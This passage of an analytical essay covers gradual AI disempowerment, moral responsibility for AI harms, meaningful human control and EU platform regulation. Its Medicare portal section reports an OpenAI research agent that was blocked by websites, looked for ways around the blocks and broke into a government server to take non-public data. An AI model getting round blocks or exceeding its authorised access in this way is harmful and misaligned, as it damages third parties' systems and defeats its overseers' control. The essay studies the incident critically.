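Critch then tells several versions of a story about automated companies. In one, software replaces managers before engineers, and in another the order is reversed. In a third, banks automate to keep up instead of losing their business to digital currencies. Each time, companies that are slow to automate fall behind, and the automated ones trade increasingly with one another. Governments cannot follow what the automated companies are doing, and people find out too late that these companies no longer need them. In the end, the companies use up resources that people need to survive.

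In these stories, competition acts as a control loop that keeps production speeding up, whoever does the producing. One way to test for such a loop is to disturb a result and see whether the system restores it. If one company stops automating and its rivals take its customers, the network has restored the trend. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the idea, adds that market structure, including monopolies, unions and regulation, explains such outcomes better than the conduct of particular firms.

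Critch concludes that developers can try to give every AI system strong preferences against pushing people aside, but that governments and companies may also have to reduce the competitive pressure itself. The five-second pause was a small remedy of the second kind, since it applied to every E-Mini trader and the exchange did not have to identify the one causing trouble. Critch also thinks some persistent processes protect people. For example, a well-run air traffic control centre keeps its safety routines as staff come and go.

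The stories illustrate a mechanism but are not evidence that it will operate. They all assume that regulators fall behind, so their similar endings do little to show how likely that outcome is. A sceptic can also ask why an automated company must abandon its owners, since it could compete as hard as its rivals and still spend its profits on what its shareholders want. Critch's partial answer is that, in the stories, even board members cannot tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. Shareholders who kept control might still neglect everyone else.

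### Resistance and its timing

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026), Jedlička objects that gradual scenarios lack social mechanisms, the recurring ways people and institutions respond to a technology and alter its course. Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes matters worse, and treat people as onlookers. But people interpret what is happening to them, and they organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may help them organise.

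Jedlička also points to differences between countries, such as the European Union's labour protections, the Chinese Communist Party's control over the economy and the lighter regulation in the United States. Early decisions can have lasting effects too, as when a British law of 1846 settled which railway gauge the country would use. Jedlička therefore thinks a uniform worldwide decline in human influence is unlikely and expects countries to take different paths.

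Jedlička uses "social singularity" for a break in society caused by people expecting a decisive advance in AI. The break may come before the advance itself. If enough voters, unions and governments act on the expectation, they may slow or redirect AI development. A warning about disempowerment could then prove false because people acted on it.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss elections, strikes, protests and revolutions, all of which can correct a society, so the charge that they include only harmful feedback is too strong. They argue that AI would weaken these correctives. A strike, for example, hurts an employer only if the employer needs the strikers. Hollywood studios still needed writers in 2023, but if software could have produced scripts that audiences liked just as much, a strike would have cost the studios much less. Kulveit and colleagues also expect governments to use AI to predict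 and suppress unrest.

The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. People would have to organise while employers and governments still need them. Jedlička has a good reason to think they might, because worry about AI has spread well before AI has replaced most workers. But when change is gradual, there is no obvious day to strike, and people whose jobs depend on AI companies may defend them. Jedlička predicts a bloc of such "AI-loyalists" and expects their opponents to organise against them.

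Jedlička also concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, that a government may entrench the existing order by crushing a revolt against it, and that events might follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts it. The critique gives good reasons to doubt a smooth decline, but not to expect resistance to succeed.

Kulveit and colleagues also consider the outcome open. They propose taxes on AI revenue, human oversight of critical decisions and faster democratic procedures. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a limit the more profit it costs them.

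### Telling disempowerment from delegation

People have always handed work to others, and a patient who lets a surgeon operate has not lost control of medicine. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegating work to AI is likewise not disempowerment in itself, because people may keep the right to decide, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can change the arrangement. They say permanent disempowerment requires that people lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back.

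Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of large corporate decisions that AI systems make, the amount these systems spend without supervision, and the complexity of legislation. These measures would show how much people had delegated but not whether they could take it back. The paper lists how to distinguish helpful assistance from harmful displacement as an open research question. Observing what happens when people try to change something would be more informative than these measures.

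| Observation | Under ordinary delegation | Under gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| People ask for a different result | The result changes and stays changed | The result hardly changes, or drifts back |
| Staff take a task back for a trial period | They manage it, at a steady cost | The cost rises each year until nobody can do it |
| A group's work becomes unnecessary | Governments still respond to its votes | Its votes and protests achieve less than before |
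| Voters correct a failure in the economy | The correction lasts | Companies use political or cultural influence to undo it |

Suppose a city lets an AI system plan its bus timetable, but once a year its transport staff plan a week of services without it. If this takes five people two weeks every year, the city has delegated the work and can still take it back. If it takes ten people a month by the third year, and by the sixth nobody remembers how to do it, the city is losing that ability. Passenger numbers and punctuality would not reveal the loss, since the buses may be running better than ever.

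A single bad result would prove little. A task may become harder to take back because the city has grown, and a protest may fail because most voters disagree with it. Evidence from pensioners is also ambiguous. They do little paid work, yet many democracies spend heavily on them, perhaps because votes are enough to protect people whose labour nobody needs, or perhaps because workers support pensions they expect to receive. Researchers would learn more by following the same groups for years as AI replaced their work, and by checking whether losses appeared in several domains together. If governments kept responding to these groups as before, this would count against Kulveit and colleagues' prediction.

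### Machines on both sides of a choice

Shopping may be an early case. In the feeds discussed so far, software ranks the items and a person chooses. In *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (July 2026), Sun considers what happens when a personal software agent chooses instead. The agent works for the user, not the platform. It can browse a shop's website as a person would or exchange data with the shop directly, and it can query several shops at once.

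In Sun's example, someone wants a light laptop with a long battery life. The agent turns this into conditions it can check: under 1.2 kg, at least 16 hours of battery life, and one of three preferred brands. The shop's recommender ranks laptops to raise sales and revenue. The user, the agent and the shop therefore have three different objectives, even if all the software works as designed.

Users may gain influence by shopping through a software agent. Countdown offers and eye-catching layouts are less likely to sway the agent, and one that compares three shops is harder to steer than a tired person looking at one. It can also combine the user's history from all three, while each shop sees only its own part. In response, shops may try to work out from the agent's requests what else the user wants, and sellers may write product data to pass the agent's checks.

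The agent can also serve its user badly by following the conditions exactly. Suppose one laptop weighs 1.19 kg and runs for 16 hours, and another weighs 1.21 kg and runs for 24. The user would happily carry another 20 grams for eight more hours, but the agent rejects the second laptop for exceeding its 1.2 kg limit before she sees it. The shop then records a sale of the first laptop, but not her preference for the second. If the shop's next model learns from many such sales, it will recommend laptops just under 1.2 kg, and manufacturers may start designing for that limit. Winner's reverse adaptation could then occur without anyone advertising to her, because the market would adapt to a number that her agent had picked.

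Sun's paper sets out a research programme and reports no experiment, so the size of these effects is unknown. It also covers only purchases, bookings and similar transactions. Sun expects people to keep choosing their own videos and music, because an agent cannot enjoy a film on someone's behalf. An agent could still filter the films before its user chooses.

This is ordinary delegation by the test of changing a request, as long as a new instruction gets her a different laptop and she can still shop for herself. Sun proposes that agents ask about unclear wishes and let users inspect and correct the resulting description before any shop receives it. She could then remove the 1.2 kg limit. If the agent only asks her to approve the payment, she can veto the laptop it picked but will not find out about the one it rejected.

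## Responsibility when many people and machines contribute

The shopper whose agent rejected the better laptop may be unable to find anyone to blame. Eight hours of battery life matters little, but people have the same difficulty after a ferry sinks or a computer misdiagnoses cancer.

### When someone deserves blame

Most philosophers accept two conditions for blaming someone, and both go back to Aristotle. The control condition requires that the person voluntarily helped to cause the outcome and could in practice have chosen not to. The knowledge condition requires that the person could reasonably have foreseen the outcome. A driver who hits a cyclist does not meet the control condition if a passenger grabbed the wheel, or the knowledge condition if the brakes failed the day after a mechanic approved them.

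*Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) adds that people deserve blame only if they also failed in a duty or took less care than others can generally expect. A surgeon who takes a fair risk with the patient's consent meets the first two conditions but deserves no blame if the patient dies.

The control condition for responsibility requires less than control in the engineering sense. A getaway driver could have stayed at home, and that is enough to make him blameworthy for a robbery that other people planned and directed. Someone can therefore deserve blame for an outcome they could not steer, and people can still be to blame when nobody controls the whole system.

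### Many hands and learning machines

The two conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge, are hard to meet when many people each contribute a little. None of them could have prevented the outcome alone, and none knew what all the others were doing. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) quotes his description of cases where it is "difficult even in principle to identify who is morally responsible".

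Da Silva also retells a case from the philosopher Philip Pettit. On 6 March 1987 a ferry sank in the English Channel and nearly two hundred people drowned. The official inquiry found that the company had been extremely sloppy about checks and management, but the courts found no individual seriously enough at fault, so nobody received what seemed a fitting penalty.

The problem of many hands can arise with only three people. In another of Pettit's cases, a committee at an employee-owned firm must decide whether to cut pay to fund a safety measure. The cut goes ahead only if a majority agrees on each of three points, such as that the danger is serious, that the measure would work and that the staff can afford the cut.

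| Member | Danger is serious | Measure would work | Staff can afford it | Would cut pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the rule |

The committee imposes the cut even though all three members oppose it. If an employee complains, each member will say that they voted against something the cut required. The employee could reply that the members also accepted the voting rule and could have reopened the question when they saw the result. The excuse applies to how each member voted, but not to their willingness to let the result stand.

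Learning machines raise a different difficulty, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias described in 2004. One of his examples is a program that learns to recognise lung cancer in microscope images of tissue. Its makers made sure that it very rarely misses a cancer, but they took much less care over false alarms, which can cause a healthy person expense and great distress. If a false alarm comes from a pattern the program learned by itself, no engineer wrote the rule that produced the alarm, and no doctor can read that rule.

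For the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich, such a case is a responsibility gap if something with only minimal agency did the act, nobody is responsible for it, and a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. The first condition rules out floods and landslides. Da Silva prefers a wider definition, under which a gap exists whenever people strongly intuit that more responsibility is due than they can justly assign. The ferry disaster could count as a gap under this definition even if some of the crew were partly to blame.

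When many people contribute to a harm, the control and knowledge needed for responsibility may be spread among them, whereas with a learning machine perhaps nobody had either. Matthias's example does not quite establish this second possibility, because the makers could foresee that some patients would receive false alarms, even if they could not foresee which ones. They had chosen to guard against missed cases instead. A drug company is in the same position when it knows that one patient in ten thousand will react badly. A responsibility gap in the strict sense requires a kind of harm that nobody could have anticipated.

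Winner observed that complex systems give everyone in them an excuse. People close to the harm can say they only carried out one step of a procedure that others designed, while people far from it can say they never touched the case and could not have known how their decisions would turn out. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, takes a similar list from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, in which people plead ignorance, hide behind their employer, or say that competition left them powerless.

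Many of these excuses are true, but each excuses only a particular failing. An engineer may have been unable to know that a video feed would upset a particular teenager, but still have known that nobody at the company was tracking how many teenagers it upset.

### Four senses of being responsible

Arguments about responsibility often go wrong because people mean different things by the word. Porter and colleagues, building on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, distinguish four senses. The table applies them to a false alarm from the cancer program.

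| Sense | What it requires | Who might bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Being one of the causes, not necessarily the main one | The program, its makers, and the doctor who acted on the result |
| Role | Having a task or a duty that goes with a position | The makers, who should test the program; the doctor, who should check its results |
| Legal | For most crimes, a forbidden act with intention, recklessness or knowledge; for negligence, a breach of a duty of care that causes harm | The hospital, the makers or the doctor |
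| Moral | Control and knowledge, and for blame also a failure of duty or care | Whoever could have foreseen the error and took too little care |

Causal responsibility is necessary for moral responsibility and for legal liability, but not sufficient for either. NHS England has advised people who investigate harm to patients to avoid the word "cause", because readers associate it with blame. Porter and colleagues respond that investigators who distinguish causation from blame can trace causes without accusing anyone, and so learn more from the accident.

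Porter and colleagues hold that software can cause outcomes and have tasks, but cannot bear moral or legal responsibility. No legal system treats AI systems as persons. Their moral argument is that AI systems cannot choose not to act as they do. A critic could reply that a model selects among possible actions. Other philosophers deny AI systems moral responsibility on the grounds that they lack consciousness or understanding. Whichever reason is right, investigators who trace a harm to a model's output still have to ask about the people who built, released and used the model.

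An account of responsibility also has to settle what each contributor is responsible for. Porter and colleagues distinguish the outputs of an AI system from human decisions, actions and omissions, and both from the consequences. A ranking engineer can be fully responsible for the decision to give sharing more weight, but much less responsible for a quarrel between two cousins over a video that spread as a result.

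### From a causal share to a share of blame

Porter and colleagues count anything that contributed to an outcome as a cause, and they do not grade causes by importance. Something contributed if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. Suppose a candidate wins an election by eleven votes to none. Six votes would have been enough, and each vote is a necessary part of some set of six, so all eleven voters are causes. But the candidate would still have won if any one of them had voted differently, so no single voter had influence over the result.

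In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure each party's responsibility when several contribute to an outcome. A party's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the party's act decisive. The degree is 0 for anyone who was not a cause.

In an 11–0 vote, one voter's choice becomes decisive only if five of the others switch sides, which leaves a 6–5 vote with that voter in the majority. So k is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six voters in the majority is already decisive, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0 because they did not help cause the win.

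| Result | Others who must switch (k) | Degree for each member of the majority | Total for the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 1.83 |
| 9–2 | 3 | 1/4 | 2.25 |
| 7–4 | 1 | 1/2 | 3.5 |
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The totals differ from row to row and always exceed 1, so a judge could not use the degrees directly to divide damages among the voters. A voter's degree also depends on how other people vote. Someone who votes the same way for the same reasons in two elections can have a degree of 1/6 in one and 1 in the other.

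The formula also leaves out everything else that matters for blame. It gives the same figure to a voter who took a bribe, a voter the candidate lied to and a voter threatened with a gun. The figure also doesn't depend on whether electing the candidate was bad.

Chockler and Halpern recognised part of this problem and defined a separate degree of blame, which averages a party's degree of responsibility over the situations that the party thought possible. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But each thought there was one chance in ten that the bullet was his, so each has a degree of blame of 1/10. This measure accounts for what each party knew, but it still does not cover threats or whether the execution was just.

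The formula is useful for measuring causal shares in recommender systems. In the earlier feed example, an engineer could put the cooking lesson above the political rant just by cutting the weight on sharing, so the engineer's degree is 1. If 5,000 viewers would have had to skip their rants to change the model as much, each viewer's degree is 1/5,000. If the engineer also needed a manager's approval and did not have it, the engineer's degree falls to 1/2. These degrees measure how close each party came to being decisive, but not who could have kept the feed on a chosen course afterwards.

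### Too few people to blame, or too many

Llorca Albareda (2025), in *Uncovering the gap*, argues that the responsibility gap for AI is an older problem under a new name. If only individuals can bear responsibility, the gap reduces to the problem of many hands. If we instead give up the individual level and accept that groups can be responsible, it becomes a question about collective agency. Which of the two applies depends on one's initial conception of AI agency.

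One way to test this is to look for a gap in a case involving only one person. Suppose someone working alone builds and runs a trading program, and it learns to mislead other traders with a trick nobody has seen before. If she should have expected some kind of trickery, she is to blame, and there is no gap. If she had no reason to expect it, the case resembles that of the driver whose newly checked brakes failed, and many people would call it bad luck. But Himmelreich's conditions would then hold, since a human trader who invented the same trick would be responsible for it. So a gap can exist, at least in principle, without many hands or a group.

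However, few important systems have a single maker, and the reduction is much more plausible for systems that companies build. The second option then has a clear advantage, because a company can be at fault when no employee is seriously at fault, as the ferry company was for its poor routines. Porter and colleagues also treat institutions as moral agents, though they think an institution's agency ultimately comes down to its members' agency. A company can apologise, pay and change its routines, but it cannot go to prison, and the cost of a fine may fall on shareholders and staff who had nothing to do with the harm.

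Kiener (2025), in *AI and responsibility*, accepts that the best-performing AI systems tend to be the hardest to control and understand, but argues that many people are responsible when such a system does harm. Kiener therefore objects to the search for a missing culprit and argues that the challenge is dealing with so much responsibility in practice.

Kiener's and Matthias's views conflict less if they concern different events. Several people may be responsible for releasing a cancer program that they knew would raise false alarms, while nobody is responsible for the pattern behind one false alarm. Responsibility for the release may be enough for a patient who wants compensation or an apology, but a patient looking for someone who made this particular mistake, as a careless doctor would have, may still find nobody.

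When many parties are responsible, each can wait for the others to pay. Courts in many countries can let an injured person recover the whole sum from one wrongdoer, who must then pursue the others for their shares. This works for money, but when twenty companies are responsible, an apology from one does not release the other nineteen from owing their own.

### Responsibility without fault

In *Faultless Responsibility* (2016), the philosopher Luciano Floridi considers good or bad outcomes that result from acts that are each morally neutral. He calls these distributed moral actions. The agents may be people, programs or teams that work through software. Floridi proposes holding every causally relevant agent fully responsible by default, regardless of intent, though this default can be overridden.

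One model for the proposal is strict liability, the legal rule that a manufacturer must pay for harm from a defective product even if it took every care. Another is back-propagation, the method engineers use to train neural networks, which passes the error in a network's output back through the layers so that the connections that produced it can be adjusted. If people know beforehand that responsibility will come back to them in this way, they have a reason to watch what their small acts add up to.

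The comparison with neural networks supports a milder rule than Floridi's. Back-propagation changes each connection according to how much a small adjustment to it would have reduced the error, so connections that had little effect change very little. Holding everyone fully responsible, as Floridi's rule does, would be like changing every connection by the same large amount.

Strict liability is also easier to justify for manufacturers than for the public. A manufacturer can redesign the product, insure itself and add the cost to the price. A viewer who lets a video run twice can do none of this, and may not know that replaying it had any effect. If Floridi's rule made her fully responsible for a riot that began with the video, she could reasonably call the rule unjust. The proposal works better as a rule about who must help repair the damage and prevent a repetition, since people can be asked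 to help without being accused of anything.

### Shared responsibility for the future

Buddeberg also treats responsibility as forward-looking, but gives people different tasks. For Buddeberg, it includes looking after what is in one's care and giving reasons to the people affected by one's actions, as well as liability for past harm. This account draws on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who held that people are jointly responsible for discovering shared problems and making sure that someone takes on the job of solving them.

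The other source is Young's social connection model, which she developed from the example of sweatshops. Someone who buys a cheap shirt takes part in the process that keeps the seamstress poor and gains from it, even though the purchase is legal and no court could trace her poverty to it. Young concluded that governments, producers, shoppers and the workers themselves share a responsibility to change the process, and that the extent of each party's responsibility depends on its power and position.

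Buddeberg finds similar conditions behind AI systems. *Feeding the Machine* (2024), a study by James Muldoon, Mark Graham and Callum Cant, describes people in East Africa and South-East Asia who prepare training data. They work long hours on very short contracts, for pay at or below subsistence level. Few users of these systems know this work exists, and Buddeberg accuses the companies of hiding it on purpose.

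This account deals with the excuses better than liability does. "I could not have known" may clear someone of blame for what has already happened, but it does not excuse them from finding out now. Similarly, someone who is powerless alone has a reason to join others.

The idea of shared responsibility is less helpful for judging whether a particular party has done enough. If everybody shares the task and nobody has a definite part in it, each can neglect it without breaking any rule. Winner mocked studies of technology that end by leaving the choice to mankind, which is "still left holding the bag". Apel's demand that somebody assign the tasks partly answers this objection, but it raises the question of who has the authority to assign them.

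Including the workers may also seem harsh. Young's reason for including victims was that they know the injustice at first hand and have the strongest motive to end it, though they often need help from more powerful people. Buddeberg concedes that the struggle against such wealthy companies does not look promising, but argues that the duty does not depend mainly on the chance of success.

### Blame for the nearest person

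When nobody works out each contributor's share of responsibility, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this person a moral crumple zone because they absorb the blame for the failure of a larger system over which they had little control, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision.

In 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. The safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, but prosecutors did not charge the Uber company that ran the tests. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent but object that she alone bore criminal liability despite well-documented engineering failures. American accident investigators had found that the software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. An attentive driver or a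 car with better software might have braked in time, but the driver's failure was easier to see.

A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation from an AI system may bear all the liability for a fault in the system. The doctor may be the last safeguard after a long series of decisions by designers, hospital managers and regulators, and is often easier to sue than any of them.

Porter and colleagues propose four tests of whether a role is fair to the person who holds it. The duties must be clear, suit the situation, be achievable and not conflict with that person's other duties. Some drivers of automated cars must agree to take over immediately whenever the car requires it. This duty is clear but often unachievable, because drivers have too little time to take over effectively. According to Buddeberg, a human overseer of an AI system would need to understand the proposed decision and how the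 system works, be able to weigh the moral and legal considerations, and have enough time. Without these, the overseer can formally veto a decision but has hardly any control over it, and still takes much of the blame.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) gives the government's first account. OpenAI's researchers had used an internal model for online research into public spending on medicine. Websites repeatedly blocked the model, and it looked for ways around the blocks.

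Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds details from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. It then found it could make the server behind the Medicare statistics portal carry out its instructions without an account or password. It retrieved public and non-public data and wrote a small test file to the server.

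The direct harm was small. Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", since the data were aggregated statistics and included no individual medical records. Ministers were angrier about how long they had waited to be told about the breach.

| Date in 2026, Australian time | Event | Days since the previous event |
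|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an inbox for tip-offs from the public | 29 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, find the email in a daily check | 1 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness, and the agency alerts the national cyber security centre | 4 |
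| 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 4 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public | 5 |

Responsibility for the break-in differs from responsibility for the delay. The break-in depended on the research task, the agent's internet access and the weakness in the server, and it probably would not have happened if any one of these had been missing. Chockler and Halpern's formula therefore gives each a degree of responsibility of 1. By this measure, the researcher who asked an innocent question about spending is as responsible as whoever let an agent without the usual safeguards use the internet. The knowledge condition may distinguish between them.

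No public evidence suggests that anyone told the agent to break in, and OpenAI has called the incident unintentional. Two of Himmelreich's conditions for a responsibility gap hold, since software carried out the intrusion and a human hacker who did the same would be responsible. Whether anyone is responsible depends on what people at OpenAI could have foreseen. The official inquiry, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, says that advanced AI is hard to predict and that even its developers do not know the full extent of the risks. But it also describes incidents of this kind as "warnings months ago".

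OpenAI could hardly have predicted that the agent would attack this portal, but it had more reason to expect that an agent with fewer safeguards, sent out to find information, might try to get past a block. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI has since added monitoring that lets staff stop training when a model misuses the internet. This suggests that the company could have had more control over the agent in June, but it does not prove negligence, because a remedy is easier to think of after an accident.

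The case for a responsibility gap is weak for the company as a whole. It is stronger for individuals, because the public record does not show who decided what, and perhaps nobody approved the whole combination of task, access and missing safeguards. That would be an ordinary problem of many hands inside one firm, as one would expect from Llorca Albareda's argument. Holding the company collectively responsible seems natural here, and the company has partly accepted this. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises as a company for both the unauthorised access and its response.

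The delay is easier to judge. The company may not have known about the break-in for up to 54 days, until its security team found it while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The size of that search partly explains the wait, but people had also left the agent without an alarm that would have sounded in June. The security team knew by 12 August at the latest. It may have needed some time to check the facts, but another 29 days passed before anyone wrote to Services Australia, and the message went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. The opacity of neural networks did not prevent an earlier phone call, because people knew about the break-in and controlled when and how to report it. PM&C found the timing and method of the disclosure inadequate.

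Of the 92 days between the break-in and the news reaching the prime minister's office, 83 (about 90%) passed before OpenAI sent its email. The other nine passed inside the government. According to PM&C, the government's procedures were designed for malicious attacks, not for a novel incident of this kind. These figures are not shares of blame, because most of OpenAI's 83 days came before the latest date by which its staff must have known, and officials spent some of their nine days checking whether the weakness was real.

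The two obvious candidates for a moral crumple zone in the incident were the researcher who had set the task and the person at Services Australia who checked the inbox and opened the email almost 36 hours after it arrived. That person was following a daily routine and had no warning that an AI company would report a break-in there. Albanese instead complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

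Floridi's rule would initially make Services Australia fully responsible too, because the weakness in its server was one of the causes. Blaming the agency would be unfair, just as it would be unfair to blame a family with a poor lock for a burglary. But it is reasonable to expect the agency to fix the server, and it began work on it after the email came to light. Young's model would give OpenAI more of the work of prevention, because she made the size of a party's task depend on its position and power, and PM&C notes that developers can see more of their models' abilities and behaviour than anyone else can.

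Legal responsibility is the hardest of the four senses to establish. A crime usually requires intention, recklessness or knowledge, and a negligence claim requires harm, of which there was little. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) relays a Guardian report that OpenAI will face no criminal penalties over the incident.

The official review recommended that the government consider a new offence of "failure to prevent". It would apply when a company's AI model does harm and the company has not taken reasonable steps to stop it. Prosecutors would not need to find a person who knew about the break-in, because the court would judge the company's precautions. Unlike Floridi's rule, the offence would still depend on fault, since a company that had taken reasonable steps would be innocent. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, wanted to rule out the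 excuse that someone "didn't know the computer was loaded". Courts would still have to decide which precautions are reasonable when an agent's makers cannot predict what it will do next.

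## Control in governance: who must be able to change what

Courts that judge a company's precautions need some idea of how much control people should keep over software that acts by itself. The best-known standard is meaningful human control, from the debate about autonomous weapons. Campaigners and many governments wanted people, not computers, to remain in control of lethal force and therefore responsible for it, but they had no detailed theory of what this required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to provide a theory that engineers could apply in their designs.

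### Tracking reasons and tracing outcomes

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that having a person "in the loop" is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on helps to cause the result, but has neither the information nor the options to change it. Deliberate action can also fall short if the person misjudges what the machine can do. They propose two necessary conditions instead:

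- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: people must always be able to trace what the system does back to at least one person involved in designing or operating it, who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible.

The conditions build on the work of the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control an action if it comes from a process of their own that responds to reasons. A driver who would brake if a child ran into the road has this kind of control even on an empty street. By this standard, nobody has to approve each act of the machine, so long as it would have acted differently for a good reason. Some writers on weapons think that careful planning before an attack can preserve human control, while others insist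 that an operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

Suppose the ranking engineers of the invented video feed learn that a popular stunt is injuring children. They lower the scores of videos that show it, and the feed recommends fewer of them, so the feed has tracked the engineers' reason. If creators then rename the stunt and the software no longer recognises it, the feed stops tracking the facts.

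A viewer who wants to be asleep by eleven is a harder case. She neither designed nor deployed the feed, so on a literal reading of the tracking condition, her reason counts only if the company cares about it. That restriction makes some sense for a weapon, which should respond to its commander, but much less for a service meant to recommend videos to her.

But a feed that also has to track its users' reasons faces two difficulties. It records what they do, which is often a poor guide to what they want, and their reasons conflict. Suppose 600,000 viewers want fewer political rants and 400,000 want more. Personalised lists can satisfy both groups, but they cannot settle what happens to third parties. If a false rumour about a shopkeeper spreads among viewers who all enjoy it, every list may suit its viewer while the shopkeeper loses customers. Somebody has to decide whose reasons take priority.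 Legislatures and courts have procedures for deciding this, but the tracking condition includes none.

The tracing condition is hard to meet in a large company because knowledge and authority are spread among its staff. One engineer knows the weights, a safety team reads the complaints, and an executive can approve changes. The company could require the executive to sign off on every change to the ranking objective after seeing the complaints. But if forty changes arrive each week and the executive has ten minutes in total to review them, the executive can be blamed for the changes without having much control over them.

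Critics object that the standard assumes a capable individual who reasons independently of the machine. In practice, people often form their judgements with the machine's help, and they tire, trust automated advice too much and lose skills they no longer use. Even an operator who could intervene wisely may be bored. A decision that emerges from many exchanges between people and software may not be traceable to any one person.

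Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly anticipate this objection, since they require more than a person's presence, and "at least one" person can mean several. But their tracing condition still excludes a team whose members understand the system only together. Airline crews show that a group with clear procedures can control what no member controls alone. The standard would suit companies better if it let people trace an outcome to a group with the necessary knowledge, authority and time.

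Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that meaningful human control is meant to avoid responsibility gaps. This aim is narrower than letting the people a system affects change what it does. A company could name a well-informed executive responsible for every ranking decision and still run its feed to maximise hours watched. Users would know whom to hold responsible, but they would need some other right to change the feed.

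### The Digital Services Act

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users and regulators some of these rights. Its strictest rules cover very large platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Four of the Act's articles matter most for recommender systems.

| Article | What platforms must do | Who gains what |
|---|---|---|
| 27 (all but small platforms) | Explain the main ranking criteria and why some count more than others; make any choice between rankings easy to reach | Users gain information, and can choose if the platform offers more than one ranking |
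| 34 (very large platforms) | Assess risks to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks | Regulators gain a written account of the risks |
| 35 (very large platforms) | Reduce these risks by reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include changing the recommender | The European Commission can challenge weak measures, though the platform chooses them first |
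| 38 (very large platforms) | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling | Users gain a veto over profiling |

Profiling means automatically evaluating someone using their personal data, for example by predicting their interests. A user who refuses it cannot choose what replaces it. The company behind the invented feed could offer a list of the most popular videos in the country, and if rants are popular, everyone who refused profiling would see rants first. It could also comply with Article 27 by explaining that it mainly considers how long someone is likely to watch. The explanation would help viewers understand the feed but not let them change the formula.

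Articles 34 and 35 come closest to a control loop, in which the platform measures a risk, corrects its design and measures again. But the platform takes the first measurements itself, and the law does not set a numerical target. The loop is also slow, because if engineers change the ranking every week, they make 52 changes between annual assessments. The platform must also assess a new feature before launching it if the feature is likely to have a critical effect, but many small changes could add up to a large effect even if none of them meets that test.

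The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The first fine under the act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading blue check marks, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The fine did not concern ranking, but the obstacles to data access still affect control over ranking, because outsiders need such data to study a recommender.

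The Commission turned to recommenders more directly in 2026. In January it extended an investigation of X to cover the risks of the company's recommender systems, including the move to one based on Grok, X's AI model. In February it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the law, citing endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and the personalised recommender. It suggested that TikTok might have to phase out endless scrolling, introduce effective breaks and adapt the recommender. TikTok can reply before any decision, but the suggested changes show that the act could let a regulator go well beyond demanding reports and influence a platform's design.

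National courts can also enforce users' choices. In October 2025 an Amsterdam court ruled for Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, and ordered Meta to make the feeds without profiling easier to find on Facebook and Instagram. Meta also had to keep a user's choice of feed in force when they closed the app or moved to another part of it. If the feed went back to profiling each time the app was opened, users would have to opt out again every time, and many would give up.

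### Recommendation power and the Digital Markets Act

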